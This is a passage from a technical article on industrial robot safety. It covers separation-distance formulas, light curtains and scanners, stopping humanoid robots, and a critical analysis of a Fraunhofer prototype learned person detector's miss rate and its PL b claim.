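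Successful attempts can also give too favourable a picture. Higham and colleagues point out that if a change stops the robot from recovering after a bad grip, those attempts become failures, and the sample of successes then contains only attempts with no bad grip. Their results come only from simulation, so it is unclear whether real robots show the same pattern.

A success rate also treats all failures alike, whether the robot stops and asks for help or throws the part.

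### What a factory test could record

RoboEval, an earlier benchmark that Higham and colleagues build on, counts collisions and object slips and also measures jerk. A factory could add contact force and clearance, which neither set of measures includes but which relate more directly to injury and damage. The table lists a proposed minimum set of measures.

| Measurement | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
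|---|---|---|
| Highest contact force | Force sensor in the wrist or under the fixture | Collisions and crushed parts, including in attempts that end in success |
| Smallest clearance | Separate tracking of the arm and of nearby objects or a dummy hand | Near misses |
| Dropped or slipping parts | Count, with the arm's speed and the landing place | Parts that could hit someone or leave the cell |
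| Repeated grips | Opening width of the gripper over time | Doubtful first grips |
| Stops and requests for help | Controller log | How often somebody has to enter the cell |

The highest force and smallest clearance in each attempt matter more than the averages. If the arm stays 50 millimetres from a dummy hand in 99 attempts and hits it in the hundredth, the average clearance is still 49.5 millimetres. The clearance measurement should not rely on the perception model under test, because if the model missed the hand, the near miss would go unrecorded.

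Engineers should set the limits before the test, based on the risk assessment. In simulation they can read clearance directly from the geometry, but simulated forces are only as accurate as the simulator's contact model, so engineers should measure force on the real robot.

### What a search can prove

If a robot strikes a dummy hand in a real test, it can fail that way, no matter how many other attempts succeed. A failure found only in simulation or generated video is weaker evidence, because it may be an artifact of the simulator. Repeating the scene on hardware shows whether the failure is real, as it did with the laptop and scissors.

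A search that finds no failures proves much less, because it covers only the changes that somebody thought of or the program could generate. RoboART's twelve changes, for example, did not include a dirty lens or an oily part. Search results also don't show how often the robot will fail in production. The altered plug with a 22.5% success rate came from a search for bad shapes, and nobody knows how often a similar plug would reach a factory. Estimating a failure rate requires cases drawn at random from the work the robot will do.

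Retraining a model to fix one weakness can create another. Goel and colleagues retrained their plug-insertion model on the plug it handled worst, which raised its success with that plug on the real robot from 22.5% to 90%. With the original plug, success fell from 96% to 87.5% in simulation and from 90% to 85% on the real robot, although they describe this performance as preserved. The drop on the real robot could be chance, since each figure comes from about 40 attempts, but success also fell in simulation. A factory that retrains a model therefore has to repeat the earlier tests as well as the one the model failed.

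## Safeguards that stop for any object, recognised or not

No test can show that a learned model will detect every person, but a robot can protect people without recognising them. If it stops whenever anything comes too close, it stops for a crouching worker, a worker in a fire protection suit, and also an empty box. Machine builders have long relied on such safeguards. These safeguards cause some unnecessary stops, and some accidents happen even when they work.

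### Fences, beams and scanners

A fence keeps people away, and a switch on its gate stops the robot when someone opens it. Where staff need frequent access, the beams of a light curtain can replace part of the fence. A laser scanner sweeps a beam through a plane, usually horizontal, and measures the distance to whatever reflects the beam.

A scanner can also slow the robot before stopping it. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, the scanner monitors an inner protective field and a warning field around it. Inside the protective field the robot stops, and outside the warning field it runs at its normal speed $v_{\text{nom}}$. In between, its speed depends on the distance $d$ to the person:

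$$v = v_{\text{nom}}\,\frac{d-d_0}{d_1-d_0}$$

Here $d_0$ is the edge of the protective field and $d_1$ is the edge of the warning field. If these lie at 0.5 and 2.5 metres, the robot slows to half speed when someone is 1.5 metres away.

This calculation does not depend on what the object is. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test system at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) whose scanners measured the position and velocity of "humans (or any moving objects)". The system used these measurements and the robot's speed to determine when to stop and restart the robot.

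Such sensors can still miss people, for physical reasons. A scanner that covers a single horizontal plane can miss someone who isn't upright, according to a passage in Automation World's *Autonomy Demands Safety* about Sonair, which sells a 3D ultrasonic alternative. Learned detectors can also miss people in unusual postures, but an engineer can work out which postures a scanner will miss from the height of its beam, while nobody can work out which ones a learned detector will miss from its weights.

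### Treating unseen space as occupied

A 3D sensor covers the whole volume of a cell instead of one plane, and its designers have to decide how to interpret a missing signal. Clara Vu, then chief technology officer of the American company Veo Robotics, explained in The Robot Report how its FreeMove system handled this. Sensors around the cell emitted infrared light and calculated distances from the time it took to return. Dark jeans can reflect so little of this light that the sensors receive nothing from the wearer's legs. If the system treated the missing signal as empty space, the robot could move into the person's legs.

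FreeMove therefore counted space as empty only if the sensors could measure something behind it. If they received no signal from a space and couldn't measure anything beyond it, the system classed it as "unknown" and treated it as occupied. It did the same for places hidden behind the robot arm or a large part, where someone might be reaching in.

The system treated any object large enough to contain a person as a person unless engineers had labelled it as a workpiece when they set up the cell. Vu's claim that the system therefore "never has the chance to fail to recognize a human" goes too far, because the exception for workpieces still requires the system to distinguish a labelled car door from a worker standing against it. Even so, Robotics and Automation News' *Veo Robotics gains ISO safety certification for FreeMove system* reports that, according to Veo, the testing company TÜV Rheinland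 certified FreeMove to PL d. If so, a camera-based safeguard can reach PL d, the usual target for collaborative robots, without first identifying a person.

Treating everything hidden as occupied also limits what a robot can do. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking*, Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues (2012) point out that a robot could do much less work alongside people if it stopped whenever something partly blocked a single sensor. They used several laser scanners and added a function to monitor which views were blocked.

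### How much distance the robot needs

Speed and separation monitoring keeps a moving robot far enough from people to stop before anyone can reach it. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 described the method in 2016. It is now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for robot cells, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, explain. The 2011 edition had only listed the method without details. Annex L of the new edition contains the formula for the protective separation distance:

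$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a person and the robot are moving towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1.0. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Person's movement until the robot is at rest | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.4 s) | 0.80 m |
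| $S_r$ | Robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | Robot's braking distance | Measured | 0.20 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it | Allowance | 0.10 m |
| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | Allowance | 0.05 m |
| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's position | Allowance | 0.05 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.30 m |

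The person's movement accounts for more than 60% of the distance. Slowing the robot also reduces how far the person moves, because the robot stops sooner. If the robot always brakes equally hard, the required distance is 0.78 metres at half the speed and 2.64 metres at twice the speed.

A light curtain can't follow a person's position, so engineers have to mount it far enough away in the first place. The standard for this is ISO 13855. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give its formula:

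$$S = K\,T + C$$

$K$ is 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking person and 2,000 for a reaching hand or arm, and $T$ is the total time until the robot is at rest. $C$ is $8(d-14)$ millimetres, where $d$ is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. With the same half-second stop and a curtain that reliably detects objects as small as 30 millimetres, the distance for a walking person is 800 + 128 = 928 millimetres. Engineers measure this distance from the curtain to the nearest point of the dangerous movement, so the formula needs no separate term for the robot's own travel.

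Both formulas depend on how fast people are assumed to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calls its separation distance conservative, but assumes a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, half the walking speed in ISO 13855, because the workspace was small. With the paper's 0.23 seconds for reaction and stopping, the lower speed shortens the distance by 18 centimetres, which someone stumbling towards the robot might need.

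Better calculations can reduce needless stops without learned recognition. Engineers often position a scanner or light curtain at a distance based on the robot's highest speed and heaviest load, and *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), a post on Veo's blog, argues that this wastes floor space. A system that continuously recalculates the safe distance can let people come closer while the robot is slow. Veo's *How Collaborative is your Robot?* (2020) says people can get as close as about 1 metre before a robot has to slow down or stop, although this is a vendor's figure and varies with the robot.

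*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also takes the robot's direction into account, by predicting the smallest distance to the person while the robot stops. If the robot in the example is moving away from the person, it gains 0.3 metres while stopping. It needs a starting distance of only 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7 metres, provided no other part of the arm swings towards the person.

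### Limits on force and speed

If a sensor misses someone, limiting the robot's force can still prevent a serious injury. Power and force limiting allows contact as long as the impact stays below a threshold for the body part that is hit. The robot arm detects the collision through its own hardware and stops, so the method works even if every camera in the cell has failed.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how the threshold becomes a speed limit. The calculation treats the body part as a spring with stiffness $k$ that can bear a force of up to $F_{\max}$. Setting the energy stored in the spring at that force equal to the energy of the collision gives

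$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}}$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Suppose $F_{\max}$ is 280 newtons, $k$ is 25,000 newtons per metre and $m_h$ is 40 kilograms. A robot with an effective mass of 20 kilograms may then move at 0.49 metres per second, and one of 200 kilograms at 0.31. The robot in the separation example, at 1.0 metre per second, would be too fast in either case.

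The formula assumes a blunt contact. Vu, whose company sold a rival method, notes that even a light robot is dangerous when it carries something sharp. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 standard therefore limits pressure as well as force. It distinguishes a brief impact from clamping and requires contacts to be measured. These measurements don't cover every unfamiliar part that a learned system may pick up. For example, an engineer may have tested the gripper with smooth brackets but not with a broken bracket that has a sharp edge.

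### Accidents that a protective stop does not prevent

A light curtain can't stop a flying part, so the cell still needs a physical guard. Braking the arm can itself throw a loosely gripped part, which tends to keep moving when the arm slows.

The safeguard also doesn't react to damage when nobody is nearby, so a picking robot can drive its gripper into a fixture in an empty cell without triggering a stop. Sometimes the damage injures people outside the zone. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, a 2026 article by Michael Bearman, describes a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018. The chemicals spread, more than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. A sensor that stops for any object would not have helped, because the danger came from the can's contents rather than from anyone being too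 close to the robot.

A light curtain detects a worker crossing it, but its beams are clear again once the worker is inside. The stop must therefore stay in force until someone resets it by hand, as it does in the cell that Ding and colleagues built. Even then, the person at the control panel may not see a colleague behind the machine. According to Automation World, IDEC's new emergency-stop system, which requires a manual reset, is partly meant to prevent accidental restarts while a worker is in a blind spot.

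Other people get past the safeguard without triggering it. Posch recounts that Kenji Urada, who was killed by a robot in 1981, climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had unhooked it. A die-cast operator died in 1984 after crossing a safety rail, even though the entrance was interlocked and he had completed a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier.

Needless stops reduce output. If passing trolleys and workers trigger 30 stops in an eight-hour shift, and each stop lasts 40 seconds including the restart, the cell loses 20 minutes, or about 4% of the shift.

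*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* aims to reduce such losses by redrawing the zones. A camera system tracks where people spend time, and software proposes a new layout and compares its cost, cycle time and use of space with those of the old one. The tracking data can help engineers place a walkway or a workbench. But it contains little about the technician who crawls behind the conveyor once a month to clear a jam, so engineers can't shrink a zone just because people are rarely in it.

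### When stopping is dangerous

If an arm has pressed someone against a conveyor, as in Goseong, stopping the arm may leave the person pinned. The brakes that keep an arm from sinking also prevent people from pushing it away. Urada's colleagues didn't know how to switch the robot off and couldn't help him until someone cut the power. Some robots could back away after contact, but reversing automatically might crush a second person on the other side.

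Cutting the power while a load is suspended can cause an accident. An electromagnet drops a steel plate as soon as the current stops. A gripper held closed by a spring keeps its grip on the plate without power, but it would also keep its grip on a trapped finger. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, ISO 10218-2:2025 covers power loss, position holding and trapping. The designer still has to choose a safe state for each hazard, and a single stop command may not suit all of them.

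EN 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines, defines several kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once, while a category 1 stop brakes the machine under power and then cuts the power. Neither suits a two-legged humanoid robot, which needs power to stay upright even when standing still.

### Keeping humanoids apart from workers

Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this mismatch the fail-passive gap. They built a cell in which a Unitree G1, a small humanoid, carries cubes between two stations. Conveyors close off most sides of the 3 by 1.5 metre workspace, and a light curtain covers the open one. When something breaks a beam, a safety controller radios a stop command to the robot, and the robot's own software brings it to a balanced stand. The robot also has a laser sensor that stops it for obstacles, but the researchers leave this out of their safety argument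 because its reliability is unknown.

The light curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, but the robot takes between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to come to a standstill. If a foot is in the air when the command arrives, it has to land first, and stopping too abruptly can make the robot fall. Ding and colleagues give a worst case of about 1.1 seconds for the whole sequence, which seems to include a radio delay of 39 milliseconds. The controller tolerates a delay of up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the connection as lost, and with that delay the total is about 1.27 seconds.

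A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in the shorter time and 2.0 metres in the longer. The curtain would have to be at least that far from the nearest point the robot can reach, and either distance is longer than the shorter side of the workspace. If the robot is walking towards the curtain, the required distance is greater still.

The researchers interrupted the radio connection in four different ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand every time. These results are encouraging, but a robot that falls in about one stop in five could also stand stably in all twelve tests.

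For comparison, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop for conventional machines, in which two electrical switches cut the power. The complete function has a PFH_D of $7.35 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, well within PL e. The humanoid's safety function has no such figure because its last step depends on proprietary balancing software that runs on an ordinary computer, and a better light curtain would not change that. The separation formula also has no term for a robot that topples towards a person. Bearman gives weights of up to 150 pounds (68 kilograms) for humanoids, so the barrier has to withstand a fall or stand beyond the reach of a fallen robot.

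No finished standard covers these robots. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial workplaces. ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. It was still a working draft in June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body ISS. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an intermediate stage at which the text can still change. DIN, the German standards body, began work on a national version in March 2026. ISO 25785-1 covers the robots themselves. A separate second part on integrating them into workplaces will follow, so guidance on laying out a humanoid's cell will take longer.

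Companies are already piloting humanoid robots, and Ding and colleagues name Agility's Digit, Apptronik's Apollo and Figure's robots as examples. Bearman writes that many humanoids in pilots run entirely on AI and have not yet had to meet mature safety standards. Agility plans to use learned detection of people in Digit, and NVIDIA announced in 2026 that Agility was building NVIDIA's safety computer and software into that system. Without a standard for the finished workplace, each operator has to justify how it separates people from robots through its own risk assessment. A fence around the whole working area is easier to justify than a stop command, because it works even if the robot falls.

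### Whether AI should carry the safety function

Bearman argues that AI should never decide whether a robot stops for a worker, because nobody fully understands how it will behave in every situation. He wants an independent system that follows defined, verifiable rules. Automation World's *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics*, an industry opinion piece, describes a layered design much like the one Kube and colleagues recommend.

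Vendors of learned sensing disagree. NVIDIA claims that traditional safety can't work once robots leave their cages and that "AI-driven safety is the key". Algorized (2026), which makes software that detects people by radar, announced a "Predictive Safety Engine" with the robot maker KUKA. According to the press release, the engine distinguishes people from objects, predicts what people intend to do, and adjusts the robot's speed "without ever stopping". The release contains no test results. The certificate it mentions, for SIL 2 (a reliability grade roughly equivalent to PL d), covers the radar sensor but not the learned model that interprets the sensor's signals.

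David Brandt of Teradyne Robotics, which owns the robot maker Universal Robots, told Automation World that AI is developing slowly in this field because safety is deterministic and AI is probabilistic. But his company is working on virtual fences that would rely on AI to keep the robot inside its area.

Bearman's distinction is not clear-cut. A trained model with fixed weights can return the same output every time for the same image, and a light curtain has a probability of failure too. His objection rests mainly on the harder problem that nobody can fully specify "a person is present" as a trigger. The objection holds for present models, but it doesn't justify the word "never", since better evidence could change the answer. His example also supports a role for AI, because a model that recognised the bear repellent might have made the robot grip the can more gently, which the conventional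 safeguard could not do.

We can check the vendors' claim of faster work against the separation formula. Algorized advertises "zero latency". If the reaction time in the earlier example were zero, the distance would fall from 1.3 to 1.04 metres. Removing the three allowances as well would leave 0.84 metres, most of it for the person's movement during braking. To bring people much closer at the same robot speed, the system would have to rely on a prediction that they will not walk towards the robot, and the robot would not have room to stop if that prediction were wrong.

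Recognition could also save time by letting the robot ignore trolleys and boxes. But if the learned filter mistook a person for a trolley, the robot would keep running, whereas a robot in a conventional cell would stop for either.

A model that can only add stops avoids this danger. It might slow the robot when it detects someone outside the scanner's plane, while the scanner can still stop the robot for anything. If the model misses the person, the scanner still protects as much as it did before. This arrangement meets most of Bearman's demands, but the robot will stop at least as often as it would without the model, so the vendors' main benefit is lost.

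The faster version needs a model that can cancel a stop, which requires much stronger evidence. If people enter the zone ten times an hour and nothing else would stop the arm, the model could miss at most one entry in 10 million to stay below the PL d limit of $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million independent entries without a miss, with people kneeling, carrying boxes or wearing unfamiliar clothing as often as they do in the real factory.

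## A learned person detector measured against a safety requirement

Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer IKS have built a prototype detector that can cancel a robot arm's stop, so that the arm keeps working when a driverless vehicle comes near but still stops for a person. In a test with deliberately difficult images, the detector missed about a quarter of the people. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine consecutive images would bring the misses below the limit for PL b if the errors were independent. However, the failures they found are not independent, and the calculation also treats a probability per group of images as a rate per hour.

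The paper's title page is dated 9 April 2026. Fraunhofer's repository lists it under 2026 in a category that includes preprints and white papers, so it probably wasn't peer reviewed. A second, undated edition contains the same figures. The work is older than the paper, since Fraunhofer IKS's *Simplicity meets efficiency* (2025) announced a demonstration of its person detection at a Munich trade fair in June 2025.

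### A robot arm that ignores vehicles

The intended workplace is a production hall where trained staff walk freely, some carrying tool boxes. Driverless trucks, called automated guided vehicles (AGVs), transport goods through the same area. A robot arm stands in the middle and makes a safety stop if the detector finds a person in the monitored area. If the detector finds only an AGV, the arm and the vehicle both carry on, because Kurzidem and colleagues don't regard a collision between the two as a safety hazard. Such a collision could still break a gripper or knock a load off the vehicle. Kurzidem and colleagues also assume that each AGV has its own non-AI safeguard that stops it for people.

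This avoids the stops that a scanner would make for every passing AGV, but like any filter that can cancel a stop, it may mistake a person for a vehicle.

The researchers built a laboratory version of this workplace. Three video cameras on the ceiling record colour images and measure distances. They cover the arm from different angles, so a person hidden from one camera may be visible to another. The researchers plan to use the distance data later to calculate how far people are from the arm.

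They also defined the detector's operational design domain, the conditions in which it has to work, using a structure based on PAS 1883, a British specification for automated driving. The domain covers the environment (such as dust, light and temperature), everything that moves (people, vehicles and carried objects), and the layout of the hall, including shadows and places where someone could be hidden. They assumed that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, move their arms and legs at 2.0 metres per second, and accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The requirement for the detector applies only inside this domain, so it does not cover a worker running at 3 metres per second.

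The domain can change during development. The researchers follow a cycle from ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. Developers write requirements, collect data, choose a model, measure its performance and look for remedies, then start again. If tests show that the detector is sensitive to something missing from the domain, the developers add it. If no remedy works, they have to renegotiate the requirement.

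### From a collision to a miss rate

The risk assessment led to one requirement for the whole system, "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel". Mechanical parts such as barriers must meet part of this requirement, and software must meet the rest. From this, Kurzidem and colleagues derived the requirement that the learned model have a "sufficiently low" rate of misses within the operational design domain. They define "sufficiently low" as PL b, meaning fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

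PL b is a modest target, with an upper limit on dangerous failures ten times that of PL d, the common target for collaborative robots. The paper doesn't include the estimates of injury and exposure that led to PL b, so a reader can't check whether the target is strict enough for this arm.

The researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to derive requirements for a model from a requirement for a whole system, and they consider it impossible to set definite performance figures for the model this way. They also want requirements that don't depend on measuring a tiny failure rate. One example is that very slight noise in a clear image must not cause more than 0.01% new errors. Developers can test this on images they already have, but the test wouldn't reveal that the model misses kneeling people.

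### A quarter of the people missed

The test set contains 2,520 frames in which the team labelled 7,532 people, or about three per frame. The detector missed 1,897 of them:

$$\frac{1897}{7532} \approx 0.25$$

The team had looked for scenes in which detectors struggle, so the share of people the detector would miss on an ordinary shift is still unknown. The paper doesn't report the number of false alarms. It is also unclear whether the count treats each camera separately. If it does, another camera may have detected some of the 1,897 people at the same moment.

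Kurzidem and colleagues attribute the dangerous situations they found to occlusion (for example by a carried box), unusual poses and unexpected clothing. They don't report how many misses each cause produced.

Extra cameras help mainly against occlusion, because a box rarely hides someone from three directions at once. But an unusual posture or suit may be unfamiliar to the model from every side. The researchers therefore chose a separate motion detector to handle unusual poses.

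### Nine pictures of the same person

A camera takes many pictures of someone near the arm, and the arm can stop if the model finds the person in any of them. If the model misses people in 25.18% of cases, and misses are independent from frame to frame, the probability of missing someone in $n$ frames in a row is $0.2518^n$. That is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for eight frames and 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ for nine. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that nine frames are enough for PL b, because the probability is then below 10⁻⁵.

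The paper states that the calculation works only if the frames are statistically independent, which it equates with having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. But directly after the calculation, it shows two functional insufficiencies, a worker bending to tie a shoe and another hidden behind a box.

A worker who bends down to tie a shoe stays in that posture for perhaps five seconds. At ten frames per second, the camera takes 50 almost identical pictures of the worker in that time. If the model misses the worker in the first picture because of the posture, it will probably miss the worker in most of the others too.

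A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose the detector misses a person in every frame in a share $c$ of situations, and in the rest it misses each frame independently with probability $r$. The probability of missing someone in $n$ frames in a row is then

$$P_n = c + (1-c)\,r^n$$

If $c$ is 20% and $r$ is 6.5%, the detector misses a person in about 25% of single frames, as in the test. Using nine frames reduces the miss rate only to 20%. Even if only one situation in a thousand is of the persistent kind, the miss rate over nine frames is about 0.001, which is 100 times the limit in the paper's inequality. Adding more frames can't reduce it further, because $c$ doesn't depend on $n$.

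The same weakness would remain if the detector did better in ordinary frames than in this test, which a supporter of the method could argue was unusually hard. If it missed only 2% of people in ordinary frames, three frames would satisfy the inequality, since 0.02³ is 8 × 10⁻⁶. But someone will still crouch from time to time, and the chance of missing a person in all three frames then depends on how often that happens rather than on the average miss rate.

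Combining frames does help against some errors. A person near the detection threshold may disappear in one noisy frame and reappear in the next, and the rule would catch that miss. The researchers could find out how many misses are of this kind by following each person through the video and recording the longest run of frames without a detection, since a count of single misses doesn't separate brief gaps from long ones.

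The rule also multiplies false alarms, because one wrong detection in nine frames stops the arm. If the model mistook a passing AGV for a person in 1% of frames, and these errors were independent, about 8.6% of nine-frame blocks would contain a false alarm. At ten frames per second, the arm would stop about every ten seconds while an AGV was in view.

### Thousands of blocks in an hour

The paper's inequality has a second problem, even if every frame is independent. The 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ is the probability of missing a person in one block of nine frames, whereas the limit for PL b is per hour of operation. The two are comparable only if a person needs protection in just one block per hour.

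The paper gives no frame rate. At an assumed ten frames per second, an hour has 36,000 frames, or 4,000 blocks. If a person is always within the arm's reach, the expected number of dangerous misses per hour is

$$4000 \times 4.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 0.016$$

That is one about every 61 hours, roughly 1,600 times the PL b limit. A person is seldom constantly within reach, but even if someone were there only 1% of the time, the rate would be about 16 times the limit.

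Using 15 frames per block could fix this error, since the same calculation then gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is below the limit. The dependence between frames is a more serious problem because no number of extra frames would solve it.

### What the waiting costs

Nine frames at ten per second take 0.9 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed in the operational design domain, covers 1.44 metres in that time. The robot also keeps moving, so in the earlier separation example, where it moved at 1.0 metre per second, an extra 0.9 seconds would raise the required distance from 1.3 to 3.64 metres.

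The arm would often stop before the ninth frame, because a detection in any earlier frame is enough to stop it. But the claimed probability applies only after all nine frames, so engineers have to plan for the full delay.

A different frame rate doesn't solve the problem. The table gives the figures for nine-frame blocks with a person always present and independent errors.

| Frames per second | Time for nine frames | Blocks per hour | Expected misses per hour | Distance walked |
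|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 s | 400 | 0.0016 | 14.4 m |
| 10 | 0.9 s | 4,000 | 0.016 | 1.44 m |
| 30 | 0.3 s | 12,000 | 0.049 | 0.48 m |

A faster camera shortens the delay but makes consecutive pictures more alike, so independence is even less plausible. At one frame per second, a walking person would look different in each picture but could reach the arm long before the camera took the ninth.

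### A motion detector as fallback

In the prototype, Kurzidem and colleagues run a motion detector alongside the learned model. The detector uses classical image processing, which needs no training, and is meant to react when the model misses someone because of a box, their posture or unusual clothing.

The paper doesn't specify the method. A simple one compares each distance measurement with the previous one at the same point in the image and reports movement if

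$$|D_t - D_{t-1}| > \theta$$

where $D_t$ is the current distance and $\theta$ is a threshold. Suppose a camera hangs 5 metres above the floor and a worker's bent back is 0.8 metres high. As the worker moves into view, the distance at that point falls from 5.0 to 4.2 metres. With a threshold of 0.1 metres, the detector reports movement whatever the worker is wearing. Distance data are useful here because a shadow changes the colour of the floor but not how far away it is.

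Once the worker stops moving, the difference is zero. Breathing moves the back by about a centimetre, well below the threshold. The motion detector can therefore miss a worker who crouches to read a label or has collapsed. The learned model also tends to miss these postures, so both methods can fail on the same person.

Engineers could instead compare each image with a fixed picture of the empty hall. A motionless worker would still show up as a difference, but so would a pallet left on the floor, and the arm would stay stopped until someone removed the pallet or updated the picture. Engineers could also keep the arm stopped after any unexplained movement until someone resets it by hand, as with a light curtain. That would protect a worker who walks in and then kneels, provided the system detected the walking.

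AGVs make the two methods harder to combine because they move too. If any movement stopped the arm, the system would lose the advantage of telling people and vehicles apart. If the system ignores movement wherever the learned model has found an AGV, the motion detector depends on the model it is supposed to back up. Both methods could then miss a person whom the model mistakes for an AGV or who walks close beside one. The paper's diagram shows both methods feeding into one decision on whether a person is present, but the text doesn't explain how the system resolves a disagreement between them.

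Both methods also use the same cameras, so a power cut that darkens the hall or dust on the lenses can affect both. Kurzidem and colleagues report no test of the motion detector and leave evaluating their remedies to the next round of development. It is therefore unknown how many of the 1,897 missed people the motion detector would have found.

### The PROTECT project

Fraunhofer IKS is developing the idea further with Fraunhofer IGCV, an institute for casting and processing technology. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a production cell with three zones. The arm runs at full speed if people are only in the first zone, slows down if the cameras detect someone in the second, and stops for anyone in the third. AGVs don't affect its speed. Motion detection is again added to help detect people who are hidden or wearing protective gear.

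Fraunhofer IKS claims that the system detects people reliably, even under difficult conditions, and outperforms light barriers. It gives no error rates, and it calls the safety of AI components an open issue. At the end of 2025, the two institutes discussed the project in Augsburg with machine builders, robot and sensor specialists, and representatives of TÜV, the German testing and certification organisation.

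The demonstration doesn't go as far as that claim. According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net*, the two institutes use the camera system as an assistance system in addition to conventional safeguards such as light barriers. The barrier still protects a person the cameras miss, but it also stops the arm when an AGV crosses it. To gain the promised speed, the factory would have to let the cameras override the barrier for vehicles, and the published miss rate of about 25% doesn't support that.

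Fraunhofer IKS has since added more methods. Its *Person and Object Detection* lists detection of individual body parts and out-of-distribution inputs, along with depth and motion analysis. These could close some of the gaps, but the description contains no measurements, and certification is still to come.

### Tests with kneeling and bending workers

The Fraunhofer count doesn't separate posture from the other causes. A test by Gritt Robotics, an American company whose robots work among crews building solar plants, comes closer to doing so. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes on a computer, first with standing figures and then with the same figures in poses taken from real images, including kneeling and bending. They kept the cameras, lighting and positions the same.

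The detector, a version of YOLO11 trained further on construction images, found 54.6% of the 968 standing figures. Its detection rate was about 17 percentage points lower for figures in the other poses. The low rate for standing figures probably has to do with the artificial images and the small construction dataset, which had only 200 training pictures. Swapping one set of standing figures for another also changed the result by about 17 points, so the difference between poses is more informative than either rate alone.

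A crouching person takes up fewer pixels than a standing one, which could explain the drop. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues selected 130 people who were well separated from others and from the edges of the image. In this group, the gap between standing and posed figures was 29 points, and it fell to 18 when the standing figures were shrunk to the height of the posed ones. Size therefore explains part of the loss, and the rest comes from the posture itself or from how much of the body it hides. A second detector, OWLv2, also did worse with the posed figures, though its result in the group of 130 was compatible with no difference.

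The same study suggests one reason why training data lack such postures. Companies often use software to estimate people's joint positions in site videos, and discard images where the estimate is uncertain. Joint positions are hard to estimate when workers kneel or bend, so this filter removes those images more often. Agarwal and colleagues identified low postures in four ways and found that images of them passed the filter at 26 to 66% of the rate for other postures. Only 84 of the 3,762 remaining examples showed a low posture. Nobody checked the discarded images by hand, so the four methods may have misjudged some of them, but all four gave a lower pass rate for low postures.

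A factory that simply records more video could therefore end up with almost as few kneeling workers in its training set as before. The researchers recommend keeping an image to train the person detector if the box around the person is correct, even if the joint estimate is poor. They haven't yet tested whether this improves detection.

### Hidden legs and people standing still

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test for road traffic in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, using eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, missed 8.1% of the pedestrians, while MGAN, which was built to detect pedestrians, missed 44.4%. The choice of detector can therefore affect the miss rate more than any single posture does.

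Hiding the lower body generally impaired detection more than hiding the head or upper body. With Cascade R-CNN, the miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when a person's right knee was hidden than when it was visible, compared with 7.6 points for the right shoulder. In a factory, conveyors and bins often hide people's legs. The figures don't transfer directly to ceiling cameras, though, because a person's own head and shoulders can cover the legs from above, and the street scenes used to train a detector may include few views from that angle.

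Khoshkdahan and colleagues also found that detectors missed people with straight, parallel legs more often than people whose legs were bent or apart. People with parallel legs are usually standing still, and a motion detector has trouble detecting people who don't move. The fallback is therefore weakest for people the learned detectors already miss more often.

A second sensor that responds to something other than shape or movement could help. *HitoMi-Cam* (2025) describes a camera that recognises clothing by how it reflects different wavelengths of light. It is intended for search and rescue, where a person's outline may not be evident. Such a camera could detect a motionless, crouching worker, but it would also react to a jacket hanging over a railing. In a rescue, a false alarm is less serious than a missed person, but frequent false alarms would be unacceptable in a factory.

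### Clothing made to be seen

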